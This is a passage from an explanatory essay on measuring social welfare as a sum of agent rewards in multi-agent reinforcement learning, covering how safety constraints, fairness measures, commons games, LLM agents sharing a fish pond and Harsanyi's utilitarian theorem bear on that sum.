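# Social welfare as a sum of agent rewards, and what safety constraints cost it in cooperative learning

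## The sum of returns and what a safety constraint can do to it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, the environment or the trainer gives each agent a number, called its reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its rewards. Researchers who want one score for the whole group often add up all the agents' rewards and call the sum the total social welfare. The name comes from economics, where a social welfare function combines the welfare of many individuals into a single number or ranking.

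Such groups usually also need safety rules. Robots should not drive into each other, and a traffic controller should not let a city centre become gridlocked. Because a safety rule excludes some behaviour that may have brought high rewards, it can seem to lower the group's score. Its effect depends on whether we measure the best result the agents could reach or the result they do reach, and on whose gains and losses the score includes.

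### From rewards to a total

The standard model of such a group is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes it roughly as follows. Every agent sees the current state of the environment, and all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the joint policy, written π, is the set of all the agents' policies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same model for agents that are language models.

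An agent's return is the total of its rewards over an episode, that is, one run from start to finish. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less, by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part, the useful quantity is the expected return of agent i:

J_i(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the list of all the agents' actions, and r_i is agent i's reward. Each agent has its own J, but every J depends on the whole joint policy, since what one agent does alters what the others receive. Total welfare is the sum over the agents:

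W(π) = Σ_i J_i(π)

Garrido-Merchán calls this quantity utilitarian social welfare, and *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives a sum of rewards as the simplest example of a social welfare function. Other examples include the return of the worst-off agent. Some researchers, such as Patel and Truong (2026) in *Co2PO*, instead average rewards over the agents before summing over time. With a fixed number of agents, the sum and the average have the same best joint policy, but they give losses of different sizes. With two agents, a loss of 2 in the sum of returns is a loss of 1 in the average, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

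Most of what follows uses an example in which two agents can bring about one of three outcomes, one of which harms somebody outside the group.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Harm to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

### One reward for all, or one each

In many cooperative tasks all the agents receive the same reward. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, trained three simulated robots to push a package round obstacles to a goal, and gave all three the same reward for their joint progress. All the J_i are therefore equal, so a joint policy that is best for one robot is best for every robot and for the sum. The sum is three times the shared return, which Zheng and colleagues count only once.

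When agents have separate rewards, adding them up is a choice. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) study networks in which each agent has its own objective and safety limit, and the group maximises the average of the individual returns. In their test case, a wireless network, someone who runs the whole network and cares about packets delivered has an obvious reason to add them up. The reason is less obvious if the agents stand for people or firms with separate interests, because a joint policy that raises the sum can lower somebody's return, and the sum alone does not show whether that is acceptable. Garrido-Merchán draws the same contrast between a common payoff, which gives an unambiguous objective, and separate payoffs, which raise normative questions that cannot come up with a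 single agent.

These questions already arise in the table, where moving from Q to P gives agent 1 two more and agent 2 nothing, so the total rises by 2. The total would also rise by 2 if agent 1 gained 3 and agent 2 lost 1. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding individuals' utilities despite such questions, but adding rewards also needs an argument, because the definition of a Markov game does not justify it.

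### Why a constraint cannot raise the best attainable total

A safety constraint is a limit on which joint policies are allowed, set for some reason other than raising reward. Write Π for the set of all joint policies and Π_safe for the set that satisfies the constraint. The constrained problem is then

maximise W(π) over all π in Π_safe

In the most common version, the designer defines a safety cost, separate from the reward, that counts unsafe events, and allows only joint policies whose expected safety cost C(π) is at most a budget d. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the allowed set this way for a single agent, with any number of safety costs, each with its own budget that the policy must meet.

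The loss at the optimum is the best attainable total without the constraint minus the best attainable total with it. It is never negative, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Let π' be the best joint policy in Π_safe. Every member of Π_safe is also a member of Π, so π' was available without the constraint.
2. The maximum of W over Π is therefore at least W(π'), which is the maximum of W over Π_safe.

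The loss is zero exactly when some joint policy that reaches the unconstrained maximum also satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes that both maxima exist, which requires at least one safe joint policy. In the example, banning P lowers the best attainable total from 12 to 10, a loss of 2, while banning R causes no loss.

The proof doesn't depend on W being a sum. It holds for any score, as long as the rewards and the environment stay the same, and it applies again to each added constraint, so tightening the constraints can never reduce the loss. "Safety reduces social welfare" is therefore a rather uninformative finding if it refers to the optimum, because the sign of the effect is already known and only its size is open.

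The size depends on the constraint's form. Four forms are common, and each affects the choice between P and Q differently.

- A limit on expected safety cost allows some harm on average. If the budget is 1.5 units of harm per episode, the agents can bring about P in half of the episodes and Q in the other half, for an average total of 11 and a loss of 1.
- A ban removes certain actions or states altogether, often with the help of a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them; here the agents are left with Q and a loss of 2.
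- A charge subtracts something from the agents' rewards for each unit of harm. At a rate of λ per unit, P pays 12 − 3λ in total, so Q is better as soon as λ exceeds 2/3.
- A suspension takes an agent out of play for a while after a violation. If both agents sit out one episode, earning nothing, each time they bring about P, then P yields 12 over two episodes, or 6 per episode, and Q wins easily.

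A ban can also cover the behaviour of the whole team. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a rule as a formula in temporal logic, a language for stating what must or must never happen over time. Gu and colleagues list several constraints related to the limit on expected cost, including a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a bound.

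Charges and suspensions leave every joint policy available and work through the rewards, so strictly speaking the proof needs one more step. It is a short one. A total from which somebody has subtracted a non-negative amount is nowhere higher than the original total, so its maximum is not higher either. (Whether the charge itself counts as a loss depends on who receives the money, if anybody does.)

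Many training methods enforce a limit on harm by applying a penalty for it. Zheng and colleagues start from the standard method, which subtracts λ times the excess safety cost from the return, raises λ while the cost is over budget, and lowers it when the cost is under. In the example, λ would hover around 2/3, the penalty per unit of harm at which P and Q are equally good. This is also how much the best attainable total falls for each unit of harm that the designer takes off the budget. A budget of zero bans harm entirely, and Gu and colleagues warn that budgets this strict may lead to poor reward.

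### What the agents reach

All of this concerns the highest total return the agents could achieve. Learning agents often fall short of it, and adding a constraint can raise or lower the total they reach after training. The change in the learned outcome is the total they reach with the constraint minus the total without it.

Banning P lowers the best attainable total from 12 to 10, wherever the two agents would have settled without the ban. If they would have settled on R and the ban leads them to Q, the realised total rises from 8 to 10. If they would have settled on P, the realised total falls by 2 if they move to Q and by 4 if they end up at R. If they would have settled on Q, the ban might not lower the realised total.

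A simple identity connects the two quantities. Call the gap between the best attainable total and the total actually reached the shortfall. Then

change in the learned outcome = shortfall without the constraint − shortfall with it − loss at the optimum

In the case that starts at R, this gives 4 − 0 − 2 = 2. So a constraint raises the realised total when it reduces the shortfall by more than it lowers the maximum achievable total.

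When agents have separate rewards, the sum of their returns can fall short of its maximum, most obviously because no agent is maximising it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), like much of the field, has each agent independently learn to maximise its own return. Garrido-Merchán works through the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own part. Its total is 2, while the maximum is 6. A ban on defection would leave that maximum unchanged and raise the total the agents reach from 2 to 6.

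A shortfall is just as possible when the agents share one reward. Garrido-Merchán's example is a penalty game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The shared payoff is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, the payoff is −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. A central controller would choose the first action for both agents. But when an agent's partner is still exploring at random, the agent's average payoff is −3.33 for the first action, −4.67 for the second and 1.33 for the third, so the third looks best. Two independent learners that start from these estimates end up with 4.

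A designer worried about the −20 could add a safety rule that bans the first action, which makes that outcome impossible. Garrido-Merchán does not add such a rule, but the arithmetic is the same. The best attainable payoff falls from 10 to 6. Against a partner who picks at random between the two remaining actions, the second action now pays 3 on average and the third pays 2, so by the same reasoning the learners move to the second and collect 6 where they used to collect 4. This is the same pattern as with P, Q and R, and no agent here is selfish. The averaging argument is a sketch of how such learners behave, not a theorem about all of them, but it shows that a constraint can raise the realised total simply by making a problem easier to learn.

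Constrained problems can also be hard to compute. Dai and colleagues point out that finding the global optimum of theirs is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. They instead look for an approximate stationary point, roughly a joint policy that small adjustments no longer improve. Constraints can also make learning worse as well as better. Patel and Truong report that MAPPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that enforces limits through an adjustable penalty, settles on over-cautious policies. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, their own method reached a mean return of 1,709 within the safety limit, against 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both methods had the same limit, so the limit itself does not explain the difference of about 7%.

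Zheng and colleagues report a starker case from a simulated road network, where six agents control how much traffic enters a shared central region. The number of vehicles in the centre is limited, and the agents share a reward for completed trips. They trained one team on the reward alone and three teams under the limit, each with a different algorithm. All three constrained teams kept to the limit almost perfectly, but they completed fewer trips. The team trained with their own method, SafeDiSTL, completed 71.4% as many trips as the unconstrained team, compared with 47.6% and 42.5% for two older methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

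With the limit in place, MAPPO-Lagrangian lost 57.5% of all trips, while SafeDiSTL lost only 28.6% and still very nearly complied. About 29 of those 57.5 percentage points therefore come from the learner and not from the limit, though an experiment with MAPPO-Lagrangian alone would have attributed them all to the limit. It is unknown how much of the remaining 28.6 points a better algorithm could recover. The loss at the optimum is also unknown, since nobody knows how far the unconstrained team was from its own maximum.

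The package-pushing task is harder to read, because there the constrained teams often broke the rule. The rule required the package to keep clear of the obstacles for the whole episode. These are the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs:

| Training method | Return | Episodes that kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 133.68 | 10.4% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.83 | 82.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.49 | 33.4% |
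| MACPO | 49.25 | 9.1% |

The MACPO team lost 84 points, almost two thirds of the return, but kept the safety rule no more often than the team trained without it, so this loss does not show how much return safety requires giving up. The return seems to depend heavily on how an algorithm divides the blame for a violation. SafeDiSTL assigns more of the safety cost to the robots whose actions had more influence on the violation. When Zheng and colleagues instead split it evenly among the three robots, the return fell to 58.91, or to 70.00 with a different way of adjusting the penalty.

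Whether a safety constraint appears to help or hurt can depend on which result is measured. In a third task, four agents had to pass through gaps between obstacles while staying within communication range of each other. The mean return was slightly lower under SafeDiSTL than without the constraint (125.11 against 130.43), a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. But the share of episodes in which all four agents reached the goal and stayed there rose from 51.17% to 71.88%. Zheng and colleagues think that agents that keep together collide less with the obstacles. The return combines progress towards the goal with time spent there, and a team can evidently score well without getting all four agents to the goal and keeping them there.

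### Who is in the sum

The ban on P has so far lowered the best achievable total only because that total left out the outsider. With the outsider included, P totals 12 − 3 = 9 and Q still totals 10. Q is now the best outcome, and the rule allows it, so the loss at the optimum is zero.

The rewards, the rule and the agents' options are unchanged, but the effect of the ban now depends on the size of the harm to the outsider. P gives the agents 2 more than Q, so the ban doesn't lower the sum if the harm is 2 or more. If the harm is 1, P is worth 11 and the ban still lowers the sum by 1. This assumes that the outsider's harm can be measured in the same units as the agents' rewards, which is a large assumption, but leaving the outsider out also assigns the harm a value, which is zero.

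Constrained learning makes this omission easy because it deliberately measures safety violations separately from reward. In the package-pushing task, contact between the package and an obstacle neither lowers the reward nor ends the episode. The reward-only team's return of 133.68 therefore leaves out any damage from violations, as P's 12 does. That team's return was 7.85 higher than the SafeDiSTL team's, but it broke the clearance rule in 89.6% of its episodes, compared with 18.0% for the SafeDiSTL team. If a rule-breaking episode does damage worth more than about 11 points of return, the SafeDiSTL team does better overall.

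## Harvesting a shared resource: how the sum is measured and what it hides

The sum of returns can leave out harm to outsiders. It can also hide how returns are divided within the group, because it measures only the total. Much of the evidence comes from games in which agents harvest a common-pool resource, one that is hard to fence off and shrinks as people use it, such as a fishery or a pasture.

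### The commons game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced a game that later researchers have reused in several versions. Agents move around a grid and collect apples. A new apple can grow in an empty cell, and the chance that it does so depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two cells:

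| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

In an otherwise full patch, an apple takes 10 steps on average to regrow in an empty cell, compared with 100 when only one or two apples are nearby. Once the agents have stripped a patch, nothing grows there until the field resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but shares the loss of future apples with everyone who would have harvested there. If it leaves the apple, another agent may take it, so it can give up the reward without saving the patch. A lone agent doesn't face this problem, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably.

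The agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is out.

Each agent learned independently by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents harvested poorly. As they improved, they picked the field bare, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. The total began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its starting level. By then the agents had learned to shoot one another, so fewer of them were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back.

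Shooting limited how much the agents harvested in this game, so a ban on firing, which looks like an obvious safety rule, would remove that limit. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and those agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

A rule against harvesting sparse patches directly addresses the cause of depletion. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested such a rule in Harvest, their version of the game. To check that individual and group interests conflict there, they prevented some agents from gathering apples where few were left. Agents earned more on average when the restriction applied to everyone than when it applied to nobody. The other rule also took options away, but it left the apples in a worse state.

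### Four measures of one group

Perolat and colleagues warned that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they proposed four measures. In the definitions, R_i is the undiscounted return of agent i, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and E[ ] is an average over episodes.

- Utilitarian measure, or efficiency: E[ Σ_i R_i / T ]
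- Equality: 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i)
- Sustainability: E[ (1/N) Σ_i t_i ], where t_i is the average step at which agent i collects its rewards
- Peace: E[ NT − K ] / T, where K counts the steps that agents spend in time-out, added up over all the agents

The fraction in the equality measure is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality based on the differences between all pairs of individuals. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same and 1/N when one agent collects everything. Sustainability is high when agents are still finding apples late in the episode. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it is 12 if none of the twelve agents gets shot.

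The utilitarian measure is nearly the same at the beginning and end of training, and only the peace measure clearly distinguishes the two. At the beginning, agents wander about and pick up what they come across. By the end, they collect slightly more and spend much of their time shooting.

The equality measure was lower on maps with walled regions than on maps where agents could not easily exclude others. On the walled maps, an agent that learned early how to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples for itself for a long time.

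Perolat and colleagues describe the utilitarian measure slightly inconsistently, first as the sum total of all rewards and then, in the next sentence, as an average over players. Their formula divides the sum by the length of the episode but not by the number of players. When the number of players varies, the total and the per-player average can rank outcomes in opposite orders.

Suppose that four agents in a field collect 30 apples each in 1,000 steps, while twelve agents would collect only 12 each. The totals are 120 and 144, so the formula gives the larger group the higher score, 0.144 against 0.120. If a safety rule limits the field to four harvesters, the total falls by 24 apples, but the average among the agents still harvesting rises from 12 to 30. If the average also includes the eight excluded agents, who collect nothing, it falls from 12 to 10. A paper that reports "average return"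 under such a rule therefore has to state which agents the average includes.

### Equal totals, unequal returns

Researchers who want a single score that responds to distribution often use Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns:

Nash welfare = (R_1 × R_2 × … × R_N)^(1/N)

For a fixed total, it is highest when all the returns are equal. The minimum rule is simpler and scores a group by its lowest return. Here are two groups of three agents, both with a total of 12:

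| Measure | Returns 4, 4, 4 | Returns 9, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 12 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nash welfare | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest return | 4 | 0 |

In the second group, the pairwise differences in return are 6, 9 and 3. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 36/72 and equality is 0.5. Because one return is zero, the product of the returns is zero, and so is Nash welfare.

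Nash welfare and the minimum rule can disagree. Returns of 20, 20 and 3 have a Nash welfare of about 10.6, well above the 4 of the equal group, but the minimum rule prefers the equal group because 4 is more than 3. The equality measure takes no account of the level at all, and three agents with 1 apple each score as well as three with 4. (Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities implies that distribution should not matter once the numbers measure the right thing, which is a further question about rewards.)

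### Clean Up, and who does the cleaning

Hughes and colleagues also introduced Clean Up, a game in which some agents have to work, rather than hold back as they do in the commons game. Apples grow in a field that depends on a separate aquifer. As waste builds up in the aquifer, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Every episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until one cleans the aquifer. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning, so each does best by staying in the field while others clean.

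Ordinary independent learners fail at this game. Hughes and colleagues changed the reward that each agent learns from, using a model of inequity aversion from behavioural economics:

u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than the others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. In the games, the comparison uses running totals of recent rewards, since two agents rarely eat at the same step. In Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead raised the collective return. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, even when only one agent in five had it, because it gave that agent a reason to punish over-harvesters.

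All this requires every agent to know what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tests whether agents can learn to cooperate without that knowledge. During training, the agents receive one another's observations and actions but not rewards. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward, then applies it to the other agents' situations to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In the main experiments, the same event gives every agent the same reward, so the estimate can be accurate.

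The learners differ in the social term that training adds to an agent's own interest. A benevolent term rises with the average outcome of the others, an inequality-averse term follows the formula above, and a third kind gives fixed relative weights to the agent's own outcome and the others' outcomes. These terms use either the others' true rewards or the agent's own estimates. The estimates can enter the reward itself or only the policy update, the training step that makes an action more or less likely. Some learners also have a look-ahead, which credits another agent with what it can expect to earn soon. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems poor even though apples are about to grow for it.

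Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner on three random seeds. They chose its settings once by collective return and once by Nash welfare, and then trained each choice from scratch on eight new seeds. These are results for Clean Up with five agents, with settings chosen by collective return:

| Social term | Source of information | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
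| None | – | 248 | 37.0 | 5.4 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 1,530 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the reward | 1,512 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the policy update | 1,286 | 214.4 | 83.1 |
| Inequality-averse | True rewards | 964 | 178.1 | 95.9 |
| Inequality-averse | Estimates, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 269.9 | 251.5 |

In the two groups with the highest collective return, the poorest agent earned nothing. These groups rank fifth and fourth of the six by Nash welfare, and by lowest return they rank below even the group with no social term. In the most productive group, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. In the last group, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

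Seeing true rewards seems to have been part of the problem for the inequality-averse learners. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating, because an agent that had just eaten looked far richer than one that was cleaning. The penalty chosen in tuning was therefore weak.

The reported Nash welfare figures make unequal groups look better off than a plain geometric mean would. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to every return before taking the geometric mean and subtract 1 afterwards, so a zero return does not make the result zero. In a three-agent version of Clean Up, their benevolent learner with true rewards ended with returns of 585, 425 and 0. The plain geometric mean of these is 0, but they report a Nash welfare of 62, which is still far below the average return of 337.

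The best inequality-averse group shared the work more equally but collected 177 fewer apples than the most productive group, or about 12% less. This drop may not be real, because with eight seeds the 95% intervals are ±289 for the most productive group and ±93 for the more equal one. The difference in the lowest return is clear: 0 in the most productive group and 251.5 ± 23.4 in the more equal one.

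Suppose a designer requires every agent to finish with an average return of at least 200. Only the last group in the table complies, with a 12% lower total but almost four times the Nash welfare. Neither figure measures the loss at the optimum. An apple is worth the same to every agent in this game, so the agents could swap roles between episodes, equalise their average returns and collect just as many apples. If the joint policy can include such turn-taking, the rule need not lower the best attainable total.

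Agents can reach the highest total reward without learning to take turns, as Mohamed and colleagues found in a smaller game called Escape Room. Five agents each choose whether to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever. If at least three pull it at the same time, the door opens and everyone standing there gains 10. The best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 per episode, and several learners reached it. But the same three agents pulled the lever every time, so they each lost 1 in every episode while the other two each gained 10.

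Mohamed and colleagues then kept a record for each agent of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and discounted an agent's gains when it had been ahead. With this record, the inequality-averse learner spread the lever-pulling over all five agents. The lowest return among them rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell to 13.08, about a quarter below the optimum. The total falls short because the agents cannot use the record to coordinate. They cannot see it when they choose an action, so they cannot tell whose turn it is, and sometimes too few or too many of them pull.

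Equal sharing thus does not lower the total reward at the optimum of this game, but it lowers the total the agents learn to reach by about 4 points. The group with the ledger still has higher Nash welfare, at 7.50 against 6.96. Both figures are calculated after adding 5 to every return, because some returns are negative. A group that does nothing scores 5 on this scale, and adding a different constant would have given different figures. The plain sum has a similar problem, since it also depends on where zero is set.

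The case for Nash welfare is weaker in a version of the commons game with seven agents. Benevolent learners with access to true rewards collected 657 in total, compared with 211 for agents with no social term, but one agent took about 560 of the 657. Nash welfare was 5.6, compared with 30.1 for the agents with no social term, and the lowest return was 0.6, compared with 27.9. These results repeat the lesson of Clean Up. But the highest Nash welfare, 42.0, came from a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents' outcomes. When Mohamed and colleagues chose settings by Nash welfare, most of the learners that put their estimates into the reward collected no more than the agents with no social term. A group can have a respectable Nash welfare when its agents are equally unproductive, so Mohamed and colleagues also report the sum and the lowest return.

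This version of the game also penalizes shooting differently. Firing the beam subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and being hit subtracts 50 from the target's, so each hit lowers the sum by 51. Inequality-averse agents with true rewards ended at −1,935, a total that only shooting can produce. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, a hit subtracts nothing directly, and a group whose members shot one another constantly reached one of its best totals. Whether a rule against shooting appears to reduce the sum depends heavily on the penalty the designer set for being shot.

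### Language models at a shared pond

Several researchers have studied the problem of the commons with language models instead of simulated apple-pickers. In the GovSim benchmark, language-model agents share a renewable resource. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agents talk and then decide each month how many fish to take from a pond. The remaining fish multiply, and the run ends early if the stock collapses.

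Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether good rules are enough to get the highest total from selfish agents. They prove that, under a certain assumption, the answer is no. The argument goes like this:

1. The world can be in one of several states. In each state ω, some joint action gives the highest total payoff, W*(ω).
2. A contract can depend only on what its terms can distinguish. If it cannot tell two states apart, it imposes the same rule in both, even when different actions would be best.
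3. Assume that under every available contract there are states, with positive probability, in which none of the best joint actions is an equilibrium for selfish agents.
4. In those states, even the best equilibrium gives less than W*(ω). The expected total therefore stays below the expected maximum, by at least the probability of the rarest state times the smallest possible loss from a joint action that is not the best.

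The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which assumes that selfish agents will not settle on a best joint action in some states. It follows immediately that they lose something in those states, so what matters is when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove it for social dilemmas in which the contract cannot verify defection, and for those in which fines and bonuses are too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. They accept that it fails if a contract can cover everything that matters or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

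Their remedy is to change the agents. A prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total:

V_i = u_i + λW

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), an agent whose partner cooperates values cooperation at 3 + 6λ and defection at 5 + 5λ, so it cooperates if λ is above 2. If its partner defects, it values cooperation at 5λ and defection at 1 + 2λ, so it cooperates if λ is above 1/3. Two agents with λ above 2 will therefore both cooperate without a contract.

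In their experiments on one-shot games, Huang and colleagues had each player choose between high and low effort as well as whether to cooperate. Contracts can't depend on effort because it is hidden. Applying their construction to the same prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2.67 if both cooperate with high effort. If both cooperate but one puts in low effort, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2.17. Each player therefore has a reason to slack while the other works, even under a contract that perfectly enforces cooperation.

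They ran 27,000 one-shot games with five language models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Prompts told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total. The agents played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with one that a separate coding agent turned into an enforcing program. This is how often the players reached the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models:

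| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents is about 60 percentage points. Without the hidden effort, it shrinks to 16 points, which is not statistically significant. That fits the theorem well. The middle row fits the paper's title less well, since models given neither instruction came close to the maximum with only an unenforced agreement. The high scores in the bottom row mainly show that the models follow the prompt.

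The success percentages also exaggerate the losses, because they count every outcome below the maximum as a failure. In the worked example, one slacker lowers the total from 5.33 to 5.17, or 3%, and the game still counts as failed. Selfish agents under enforced contracts received 63% of the prosocial payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and 87% in the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if everyone else does. The stag hunt had the larger gap in the percentage of successes, 68 points, but the smaller loss in payoff.

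Huang and colleagues made 900 runs of the pond scenario with six levels of prosociality. From the lowest level to the highest, the total catch rose by about 120, the fish stock survived about four months longer, and equality improved by 0.062. In Clean Up, the total and the equality of its distribution did not rise together.

The enforced contracts at the pond are a more direct test of how much total reward is lost to a safety constraint. Agents could agree to cap the catch, and a program then enforced the cap. When the fish multiplied at a fixed, known rate, enforced contracts lowered the total catch by 27.7 (± 21.5) compared with no contract. The stock tended to last longer, but the agents had set caps far below what the pond could sustain and rarely revised them. Among runs with a provably inefficient contract, they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the inefficient rounds. Because the growth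 rate was known, the agents could have set the cap at the sustainable level, so much of the loss comes from setting it too low rather than from having a cap.

Huang and colleagues also report lower efficiency under enforced contracts (0.65) than in the least prosocial groups without a contract (0.84), but this comparison is less reliable. They calculate efficiency by dividing the catch by the sustainable catch, with a maximum score of 1, and they recompute the sustainable catch every month from the remaining fish. Suppose a pond holds 100 fish and the stock doubles each month. A group that takes 50 fish a month for a year catches 600 and scores 1. A group that takes all 100 in the first month also scores 1, because the sustainable catch is zero once the pond is empty. The total catch doesn't have this defect, so it is better evidence that the caps were too tight.

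Prosocial agents in this sense value the total reward, which doesn't show how the reward is divided. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a sum can produce unfair outcomes, but say they designed their experiments so that the outcome with the highest total is also fair and the best for each individual. Clean Up doesn't guarantee this, and the two groups there that left their poorest agent with nothing were both made up of benevolent learners, whose objective also adds the others' outcomes to their own. Language models that allocate resources can also prefer a higher total. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that they favoured efficiency over equality.

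The W in the prosocial agent's objective also covers only the agents in the game. In the earlier example, agent 2 receives 5 under both P and Q, so a selfish agent 2 has no reason to help bring about P. A prosocial agent 2 does, because P raises the agents' total and W leaves out the harm to the outsider.

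## Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, applied to rewards

The sum of returns ignores who gets what, and Nash welfare and the minimum rule can rank the same groups differently. Anyone who uses the sum therefore needs a reason to prefer it, and John Harsanyi offered one. By the 1950s, the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable individual satisfactions had lost much of its standing among economists. They generally agreed that an outcome is better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, but otherwise left the choice of formula to each person's value judgements. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a few premises about risk imply that the formula must be a weighted sum.

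### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose we give Ann's worst outcome the number 0 and her best the number 1. If she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, x gets the number 0.7. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, named after the two founders of game theory. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, she then prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, as long as her ranking obeys four axioms:

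- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a mixture of A and C is better than the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Economists call the last premise Pareto indifference. Harsanyi used society's ranking to mean any one person's judgement of what is best from a social standpoint, so the theorem does not require a collective mind.

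Coulhon and Mongin (1989) give the conclusion as a formula for society's utility U, in which u_i is the utility of individual i, and the weights a_i and the number b are constants:

U = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_N u_N + b

The proof is short for two people if any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Let (x, y) mean that Ann gets x and Bob gets y. Let x0 and x1 be outcomes with utility 0 and 1 for Ann, let y0 and y1 be outcomes with utility 0 and 1 for Bob, and set U(x0, y0) = 0.

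1. Compare two lotteries. Lottery L gives (x, y) or (x0, y0) with equal probability. Lottery M gives (x, y0) or (x0, y) with equal probability.
2. Under both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of x or x0, and Bob has an even chance of y or y0. Each of them is indifferent between L and M, so society is too.
3. Society ranks lotteries by expected utility, so ½U(x, y) = ½U(x, y0) + ½U(x0, y). Doubling both sides gives U(x, y) = U(x, y0) + U(x0, y).
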